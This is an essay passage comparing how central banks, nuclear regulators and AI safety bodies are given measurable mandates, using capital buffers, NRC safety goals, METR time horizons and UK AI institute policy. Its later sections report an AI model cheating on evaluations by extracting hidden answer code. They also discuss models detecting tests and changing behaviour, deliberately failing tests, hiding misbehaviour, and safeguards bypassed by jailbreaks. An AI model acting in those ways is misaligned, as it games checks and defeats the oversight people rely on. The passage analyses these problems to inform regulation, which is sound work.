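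Between the letter and the reply, the committee lowered its benchmark for the capital that the banking system needs from about 14% to about 13% of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. It had announced a review months earlier, so the letter can't be the whole explanation. But no published measure shows whether the committee had learned that banks were safer or had become more willing to accept the risk of a crisis. A comparable change to an inflation target would require a public letter from the Chancellor.

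### How the committee uses numbers

The FPC publishes a set of indicators, including bank capital, house prices and household debt. The best known is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between household and business debt as a share of GDP and its long-run trend. Under international banking standards, it is a guide to setting the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. The suggested buffer is zero while the gap is below 2 percentage points and rises steadily to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10. A gap of 6 would give a buffer of 1.25%, or £1.25 billion for a bank with £100 billion of such assets.

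The gap was above 2 points in Britain before the 2008 crisis, so the guide might have helped then. Afterwards it became useless, because the boom had pushed the trend up so far that the gap stayed well below zero for years and the formula kept giving a buffer of zero. The committee used its own judgement instead. In 2019 it decided that the buffer should be about 2% when risks are neither high nor low. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, it cut the buffer from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending.

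Stress tests provide another check. The Bank writes a scenario, works out each large bank's losses and compares its remaining capital ratio with a minimum, called the hurdle. Suppose a bank starts with a capital ratio of 14% and the hurdle is 7%. It passes if the scenario lowers its ratio by 4 points, but if the ratio falls by 8 points, it must raise more capital or take fewer risks. In 2015 the Bank announced that it would make its main scenario harsher when risks were building up, which partly addresses the worry that banks look safest in a boom.

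The test covers only the risks its designers think of. In September 2022, after an unexpected package of tax cuts, the price of British government bonds fell so fast that pension funds using borrowed money had to sell their bonds, which pushed prices down further. The Bank had to buy £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. Officials had looked at the pension funds' borrowing in 2018, but prices moved further than the funds had prepared for. The bank stress tests, on which the committee had spent most of its effort, also left out these funds.

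### How much should ministers decide?

Tucker proposes replacing "stability" with a standard of resilience, which would move part of this choice to politicians. Suppose banks need capital of 7% for their creditors to trust them. If politicians want the system to survive a crisis that reduces banks' capital by 5 percentage points, the regulator should require 12%. If they want it to survive a loss of 8 points, the regulator should require 15%. Politicians would choose how severe a crisis the system must survive, and so how much risk society will bear, and the regulator would work out the capital. The FPC already works out the capital, but it also largely chooses the severity.

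*Central Bank Independence Revisited* (2016), by Ed Balls, James Howat and Anna Stansbury, proposes keeping interest rates insulated but giving elected politicians a larger role in financial stability. Balls had helped to design the Bank of England's independence as a Treasury adviser in 1997. There are good reasons for treating the two differently. Financial stability has no agreed numerical target, governments usually have to pay when a crisis comes, and the tools fall on particular groups of people. In 2014 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that lenders make no more than 15% of new mortgages at 4.5 or more times the borrower's income, a limit that mattered most to young buyers in expensive cities.

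Ministers benefit from booms, so a Chancellor who can veto a mortgage limit will be tempted to do so before an election. Insulation is meant to prevent this kind of broken promise. Tucker's division seems better than a veto because politicians would choose a level of resilience in advance, before they know which borrowers it will inconvenience, and would have to change it in public.

### "Adequate protection"

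American nuclear regulators have had more freedom than the FPC, and for much longer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but left the regulator to decide what that meant in practice. The job later passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the early regulators never directly addressed how safe was safe enough. They imagined severe accidents, made cautious assumptions about them, and required several independent barriers between the fuel and the public, an approach called defence in depth.

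Nobody had a method for estimating the overall risk until 1975, when a large federal study introduced probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the ways equipment and operators can fail, estimate how likely each failure is, and combine the estimates into the probability of an accident. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both told the agency to state its safety objectives more clearly.

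The proposals that followed differed widely. An engineer at the utilities' research institute suggested that a nuclear plant should add at most about 1 in 10,000 a year to anyone's risk of death, comparable to the ordinary risks of living. An industry association proposed 1 in 100,000. The NRC's outside advisers wanted to give extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that an accident killing 1,000 people would count as almost 4,000 deaths. No calculation could settle which proposal was right, because they differed on the acceptable risk level, which is the amount of risk that someone with authority decides society will bear.

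The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its own safety goals in 1986, after two workshops, a public draft and a two-year trial. Its general goal was that nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health of people nearby or of society. It also set two numerical targets. For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should be no greater than 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. Many people in the industry had wanted 1%. The Commission thought 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

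The area over which risk is averaged can matter as much as the percentage. The 1982 draft averaged cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Suppose 10,000 people live within 10 miles and each faces an added risk of 4 in a million a year, while the 990,000 people living further out each face 0.1 in a million. The average over 50 miles is about 0.14 in a million, which meets the goal of about 2 in a million, but the average over 10 miles is 4 in a million, which does not.

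### From death rates to reactor frequencies

An inspector can't observe a resident's added risk of death, so the NRC needed measures tied more directly to the reactor. Its staff chose two measures, how often the core, which holds the fuel, would be severely damaged and how often an accident would release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby could leave. The table shows how these measures relate to national death rates.

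| Step | Prompt death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| National risk per person per year | About 5 in 10,000 (accidents) | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Goal: 0.1% of that | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Chance that the accident kills a given neighbour | About 3%, after a large early release | About 0.4%, after core damage |
| Accident frequency that just meets the goal | 1 in 60,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 reactor-years |
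| NRC benchmark | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The percentages in the third row are cautious figures that NRC staff took from studies of existing plants. Dividing each goal by its percentage gives the frequency in the fourth row, and the benchmarks are stricter than those frequencies. By 1981, before this calculation was done, the NRC's advisers and the industry had both proposed a benchmark of 1 core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The industry reasoned that a country with many reactors should not have an accident like Three Mile Island more than once every few decades.

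The percentages have changed far more than the benchmarks. EPRI, the utilities' research institute, cites a later NRC study in which the chance of prompt death was about 1.5 in a million for one plant, instead of 3%. With that figure, a plant that only just met the benchmark for large early releases would be about 33,000 times safer than the goal requires. The accident death rate behind the goal changes too. About 227,000 Americans died in accidents in 2022, or 6.8 in 10,000 people, many of them from drug overdoses. If the NRC recalculated its goal, reactors could pose more risk and still meet it, because Americans' risk from other accidents has risen.

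A substitute measure can also change the policy by accident. In 1986 the Commission proposed a further guideline that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. The staff spent several years trying to define it and found that any workable definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. The Commission let them stop in 1993.

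The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals omit some of what people fear about nuclear accidents. They limit the risk to an individual, so a plant beside a city can meet them as easily as one in a desert. They also don't cover land contamination. The commission's staff considered adding a land goal in 2000 but thought the tools for predicting contamination were too weak. In 2011 the Fukushima accident forced over 100,000 people from their homes, although radiation caused almost no immediate deaths. The commission reconsidered the question and decided only to update its guidance on costs and benefits.

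### How could anyone tell whether the reactors met the goal?

If about 95 American reactors each met the benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the country would expect about one such accident a century. A decade without one is weak evidence that they meet it, because the chance of such a decade is 91% if they do and 39% if they are ten times more dangerous. Worldwide, five large reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years, a rate 2.5 times the benchmark. But Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, argues that such global averages are of little use to regulators because they assume that past, present and future reactors are interchangeable.

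Risk assessments supply the missing numbers, but the estimates can change greatly when analysts revise them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry's safety record, compared two Tennessee plants, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, which have the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident, then revised the figure to twice as likely. In 1990 the Commission concluded that the uncertainties were too large for the numbers to serve as licensing standards.

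The Commission's numerical goals never replaced "adequate protection", which remained a judgement about each plant. The Commission normally presumed that a plant met that standard if it complied with the regulations. It used the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough. The goals also help the Commission decide when to order improvements beyond adequate protection, where it may consider costs. For example, it counts a reduction in core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 as clearly substantial.

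The NRC also studies precursors, events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. If 1 precursor in 1,000 became an accident, reactors that meet the benchmark would produce about ten precursors a year, and reactors ten times more dangerous because they broke down more often would produce about 95. The regulator would notice the difference within a year instead of a century. But if the reactors were more dangerous because their emergency systems were worse, the count would stay at ten, so the regulator has to test those systems as well.

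In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had known that plants of this type could crack there. Its staff had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed this largely to spare the owner the cost of shutting down earlier. Congress held hearings, and the NRC tightened its inspections. People could identify the failure from the agency's conduct without knowing whether the plant had met the safety goal, which supports the view that outsiders can hold a trustee to account without a measured outcome.

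### What the 2025 order changed

An open standard burdens the companies a body regulates, which helped bring back political control. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, contrasts "licensing by order", in which officials judge each application against broad principles, with "licensing by rule". Licensing by order suits new designs but makes decisions hard to predict. White works for a group that promotes advanced reactors, but he can point to a Congressional Budget Office finding that changing requirements were a major cause of delay in the 1970s.

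A 2024 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its mission statement to include working efficiently and not unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14300* (2025), which orders staff cuts and gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the agency must also rewrite its rules within 18 months, "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy" for the economy and national security. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners.

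The words "adequate protection" are still in the statute, and the order doesn't replace them with a number. But for decades the Commission decided for itself how to weigh safety against cheaper or faster power, and now the president tells it which to favor. This probably matters more than any change to the benchmarks would have.

The rules that followed don't all move in the same direction. One new set, Part 53, began with a 2019 law and covers all reactor designs. The NRC's staff wanted to make the 1986 health goals a condition of a licence, which would have turned them into a real target for the first time, but White reports that the commissioners rejected this. Under the final rule, which the NRC issued in 2026, applicants propose their own risk measures and the level they will meet, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*. Some numbers stay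 fixed, including a dose limit of 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the site in the accidents that designers must plan for, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. A company that chooses its own measure is in much the same position as the New Zealand central bank when it calculated "underlying" inflation, except that the regulator must approve the company's choice.

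In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" while keeping its numerical dose limits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The existing rules combine a fixed limit with an open-ended duty to reduce doses below it. Under the proposal, a plant already under the limit would have no general duty to reduce its workers' exposure further, even if it could halve that exposure cheaply. Supporters doubt that very small doses do any harm, which would mean the duty wastes money. If such doses are harmful, removing the duty will leave people less protected.

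### Measuring what comes before the disaster

Both regulators replaced an outcome they could rarely observe with something they could check more often. Bank regulators check whether banks could absorb a given loss, and nuclear regulators check whether a reactor could lose its cooling and whether the containment building would then hold. This approach requires an explanation of how the disaster happens, a measurable step on the way to it, and a limit strict enough to allow for mistakes. The regulator must also keep checking that the step still leads to the disaster. Northern Rock passed because its supervisor measured capital and missed the danger in how the bank borrowed.

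Bank and nuclear regulators can also estimate the link from experience. Economists have records of well over a hundred banking crises, and they broadly agree that banks fail when losses exhaust their capital or lenders withdraw their money. Reactor engineers have seventy years of records on pumps, valves and operator errors. Meltdowns are very rare, but they result from combinations of failures that engineers have often seen separately, so engineers can estimate how likely they are.

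Advanced AI has a much shorter history than nuclear reactors, and developers replace their systems every few months, so Apostolakis's objection to treating past and future reactors as interchangeable applies with more force. Researchers have described several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, including deliberate misuse and systems that escape human control, but they haven't agreed on the steps that would lead to one or how likely each step is. A regulator could still count near misses, inspect safeguards and require a developer to show that it can shut a system down. But it could not yet turn a limit on any of these into a probability of disaster, as the NRC did in the table above.

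## Does AI risk have a measure that a mandate could name?

To give an AI safety body a target like the Bank of England's, a government would need a measure like the Consumer Prices Index. Researchers and developers already publish several candidates, including the computing power used to train a model, the length of the tasks it can complete, its test scores, and the number of incidents involving AI.

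Such measures can go wrong in three ways. A measure saturates when models reach the top of its scale, after which better models score no higher. People can also game a measure by improving the score without improving what it stands for. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in the 1970s that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now also apply his observation, known as Goodhart's law, to school exams and hospital waiting times. Finally, a measure may track capability, or what a model can do, when the government cares about harm.

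Capability and harm can even move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model. Its safeguards stop 90% of them, and 20% of the rest succeed, for a total of 20. A successor is twice as capable, so 40% of the attempts that get past its safeguards succeed. But its safeguards stop 99% of attempts, so the total falls to 4. If thieves steal the successor and remove its safeguards, 400 of the same 1,000 attempts succeed. A capability test would give the same result for the successor in both cases.

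### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. European law uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and some American state laws use 10²⁶. Compute has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a test score can, and the developer knows the figure before anyone uses the model. Outsiders can also check it roughly, because a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days.

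Compute is an input, and developers keep changing how much ability they get from it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. GPT-5 was still the stronger model. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI getting more out of the further training that follows a model's first long training run.

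A fixed compute threshold loosens as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, a level that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years, and developers could reach it without crossing a limit of 10²⁶. Someone would have to keep lowering the limit, and would need another measure of ability to know by how much.

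Recent evidence from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raises the same problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, sent researchers to the company for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 2026 report found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and attributed most of the acceleration to the help researchers got from AI.

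Others read the evidence differently. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. But if METR is right, a body that watched only training compute would have noticed nothing unusual.

### Task length

METR also produces the measure that comes closest to a headline figure for AI. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models master most tests so quickly that nobody can draw a long trend line on any one of them. METR got around this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time that skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which in simplified form is:

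p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A mandate would have to say which success rate counts. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, based on METR's data. These figures imply a β of about 0.6, and on the same curve the model's 95% horizon would be about 5 minutes. A company that wants to leave a system unsupervised needs a high success rate, but a criminal who can easily try again may need only one success in twenty.

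When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026, the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

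| How METR counts the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not regard any of them as robust. METR's usual method makes sense for someone who wants working software, because a cheated solution is useless to them. It makes less sense for a regulator worried about AI systems breaking out of their restrictions, because that regulator might count extracting hidden code as a success. The dispute over scoring is therefore partly about which harm matters.

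METR was also running out of hard enough tasks. It can place a model on the scale only if the model fails some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In March 2026 METR also corrected its modelling, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

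The human completion times behind the scale add further uncertainty. METR's analysis averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. An error in the human times as large as the normal variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

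Equal increases in AI time horizons also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A body told to act when horizons rise tenfold would be reacting to quite different amounts of progress, depending on where they started.

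Horizons also provide little information about messy work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks can be scored automatically, rarely penalize mistakes and involve no other people or AI agents. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks, and some of the gap arises because experts finish tasks faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed. Still, the gap is large enough that a safety body could report alarming or reassuring numbers about the same models, depending on which measure it used.

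Measures from the last two months of 2026 confirm that a single number can hide large differences between types of task. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But in a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection. One task required models to design new ways of testing AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

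METR has also tried a measure without an upper limit, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent stops being better value than people. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. The measure avoids saturation, but METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and training speed is only distantly related to harm.

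### Replacing worn-out tests

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, one of the main tests of AI coding. The test has 500 real problems from open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes a set of automatic checks. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and judged that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the test, had checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that always wrote correct code might therefore have scored about 84%, while one that remembered the expected answers could have scored more.

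This can happen without deliberate cheating, because companies collect training data from the same public websites where the problems appear. But developers do have a motive to score well. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing to outdo each other on METR's time horizons, even though the scores have no legal consequences. If a regulator could block a model for scoring too high, companies would have the opposite motive and might train a model to fail the tests.

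Consumer price indices also go out of date as people change what they buy. Statisticians price the old and new baskets for the same month and join the two series there. METR did something similar in January 2026, when it measured 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so the ratio of GPT-5's estimate to theirs grew by factors of 2.4 and 3.6. METR noted that the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide. An inflation series that could shift this much when its basket changed would not make a good target.

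Cyber tasks show how much a trend can change even when the measure stays roughly the same. Britain's AI Security Institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI systems can complete without human direction. In December 2025 the length of some of these tasks was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By May 2026 the institute had found that newer models were ahead of the trend, and its calculation from METR's software tasks gave a doubling time of about four months. A government that wanted to act before four more doublings would have 32 months at the eight-month pace and 16 at the four-month pace.

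These series measure capability. The government said explicitly that the institute's report did not assess real-world risk. A model that finds software flaws faster can help defenders as well as attackers, and the length of the task doesn't show which side gains more.

### Counting incidents

Incident counts come closer to measuring harm. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack that forced services offline at the work and pensions ministry the week before.

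Better detection can produce a jump like this. Suppose criminals use AI in 100 attacks every month. If investigators recognise AI's role in 5% of them, they record 30 over six months. If they then learn to recognise 35%, they record 35 in November alone, although the attacks have not changed. Burnham may well be right that attacks increased, and other evidence could show it. But a body whose success depended on a low count would have a reason to look less hard. A brief outage and the loss of a national payments system would also each count as one incident.

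Unlike with reactor precursors, nobody yet knows how many AI incidents of a given kind precede a disaster, or whether smaller versions of the worst kind would happen first.

### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested, a problem called evaluation awareness that price collectors do not face. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research showing that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment during its tests of the model.

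This makes good results hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. A target needs a direction that everyone agrees is better, and the rate of observed misbehaviour doesn't have one when models may be hiding it.

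Researchers disagree about whether more access would solve this. METR argues that outsiders can't settle the question with ordinary tests before release, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Rost thinks even full access to a model and its training records would not be enough. METR's more modest claim seems safer for now, because Rost relies on one person's ratings of six arrangements and presents the patterns he finds as hypotheses.

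### Could the target be the catastrophe itself?

A government could try to skip these substitutes and limit the chance of catastrophe directly. Suppose it decides that society will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a catastrophe caused by AI. If 20 advanced models are in use, dividing that chance equally gives each model a limit of 1 in 200,000 a year.

To confirm that the models meet this limit, a regulator would need a catastrophe-free record long enough that more dangerous models would be very unlikely to match it. If each model-year carries a risk of p, the chance of n model-years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). For 95% confidence, this chance must fall to 5%, which requires np to be about 3. With p at 1 in 200,000, n is about 600,000 model-years, which twenty models would take 30,000 years to accumulate.

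Having more models doesn't shorten the wait. With 200 models, a record would accumulate ten times as fast, but each model's share of the limit would be ten times smaller. The same is true if the regulator counts every running copy of a model separately. Only a looser limit helps:

| Tolerated chance of a catastrophe, all models together | Years without one needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 a year | About 30 |
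| 1 in 100 a year | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | About 30,000 |

Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only risks above about 26% a year. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, although most of the record would describe models no longer in use. A single catastrophe would be strong evidence that the models had exceeded the limit, but by then the regulator would have failed.

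### What a regulator can measure

Some narrower risks can be measured usefully. The British institute times how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. This time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. This measure is closer to harm than a capability score, because it measures a defence that an attacker would have to beat. However, the institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested, and the time depends on how skilled its experts are.

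A noisy measure can also be good enough when a model is far below the danger level. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged it a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. A mandated limit of 160 hours, about a month's work, would have been about 27 times the top of that range. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same limit would fall between the estimates of 71 hours and more than 270 hours. Time horizons could have supported a limit in 2025, but they became unreliable as models approached the levels where a limit might be needed.

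The trend may be more dependable than the level. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation. This supports publishing a regular series, although METR's larger set of tasks had already lowered the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. A growth rate also does not show how much risk is acceptable.

Developers already act on capability thresholds, which don't always need a number. OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" level for AI that improves itself. METR had no robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it concluded from other test scores and the long-run trend that the model fell short of this level. This resembles how American nuclear regulators decide what "adequate protection" requires. People outside the company can examine the reasons and disagree with them.

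But someone has to interpret a threshold stated in words. Anthropic's policy refers to "dramatic acceleration" of its research. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it considered whether AI had dramatically accelerated the company's research, but it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold. After the November report, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, in a comment that the blogger thezvi quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

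Outsiders can't easily settle that disagreement, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Central banks are judged on inflation figures that others produce, but METR can study a company's unreleased models only with the company's permission. METR warns on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that limited capacity may delay its measurements or make it skip some models. It also cautions the public not to rely on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

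## What are AI safety institutes and AI offices told to do?

METR needs a company's permission to study an unreleased model, and so do most public bodies that do similar work. Britain, the United States and South Korea each have a technical institute that tests models and advises officials but can't order a developer to do anything. The European Union and New York State have offices that supervise developers under a law. New York's office is the newest, and its law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

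| Body | Legal basis | Who wrote the objective | Who can change it | Who appoints the head | Powers | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute; part of the science department | Ministers | Ministers | The department | Tests models if developers agree | The department's; about £66 million a year in 2025 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A Commerce Department decision | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Department | Tests models if developers agree | Part of a larger agency's; up to $10 million in 2024 |
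| EU AI Office | A Commission decision and the AI Act | The European Parliament and Council | Parliament and Council; the Commission can amend the compute threshold | The Commission | Demands documents, tests models, orders restrictions, imposes fines | The Commission's |
| New York's office | RAISE Act | The state legislature and governor | The legislature and governor | The state's financial regulator | Makes rules and collects reports; the attorney general seeks fines | Fees from large developers |
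| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act | The National Assembly | The National Assembly | Its host, a state-funded research institute | Research and testing | Government contributions |

In every row, the people who appoint the head are politicians or answer to politicians.

### Britain's institute and its ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Parliament passed no law for this, because ministers can set up a team inside a department without one. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* included both safety and security in the institute's scope. It argued that only governments can test for some national security risks, since such tests require very sensitive knowledge.

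In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, fraud and help with chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because the institute had covered security from the beginning and continued to study how people might lose control of AI systems. But Kyle could make the change by announcement, whereas New Zealand's governments had to change the law to add and remove their central bank's employment goal.

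The AI Security Institute chooses much of its own work within the limits ministers set. It lists cyber misuse, criminal misuse and the misuse of AI's scientific abilities among the risks it studies, and says the list may change as it hears from governments, society and national security officials. Ministers have also given it aims that could conflict. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute works to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth" while also helping companies to assess and manage the risks. He did not rank the two aims, whereas Parliament put price stability above growth when it set the Bank of England's aims.

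The institute also does not advise on policy in public. When the institute published its first report on AI trends, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said the report was not meant to make policy recommendations. The institute can therefore report that a model helps amateurs with dangerous laboratory work, but someone else decides whether the model should go on sale.

### Testing by invitation

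The institute sees models before release because developers have agreed to show them. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, the government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. Both statements could be true, since each developer makes its own agreement.

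The United States government can also affect which models British testers can access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review finished. In September the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, only organisations inside the US could use Mythos 5.1. Narayan later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

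A British law requiring access would help but might not be enough. Most developers of advanced models are American or Chinese, so Britain's main threat would be to keep a model off the British market. A company that earned little in Britain might accept that, and British firms would then lose a tool that their foreign competitors could use. Developers can also release a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, after which no regulator can withdraw it.

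### The letter of 29 November 2026

At the end of November, the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that current safety techniques have significant limitations. The Straits Times quoted them as finding "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Burnham read other passages to a committee of senior MPs, and LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reproduces them. The directors reported that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this was accelerating. They thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this and about whether AI could build better AI without human involvement.

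The directors claimed only a lack of evidence that safety techniques will work, not evidence that they will fail. What that lack implies depends on who should bear the burden of proof, which someone has to decide. It is a reason to stop if developers must show that a model is safe before they train or release it, but a reason to carry on if the government must show that the model is dangerous. The word "adequate" also needs a standard. American nuclear regulators spent decades working out what "adequate protection" required, and Britain has no comparable AI statute to interpret.

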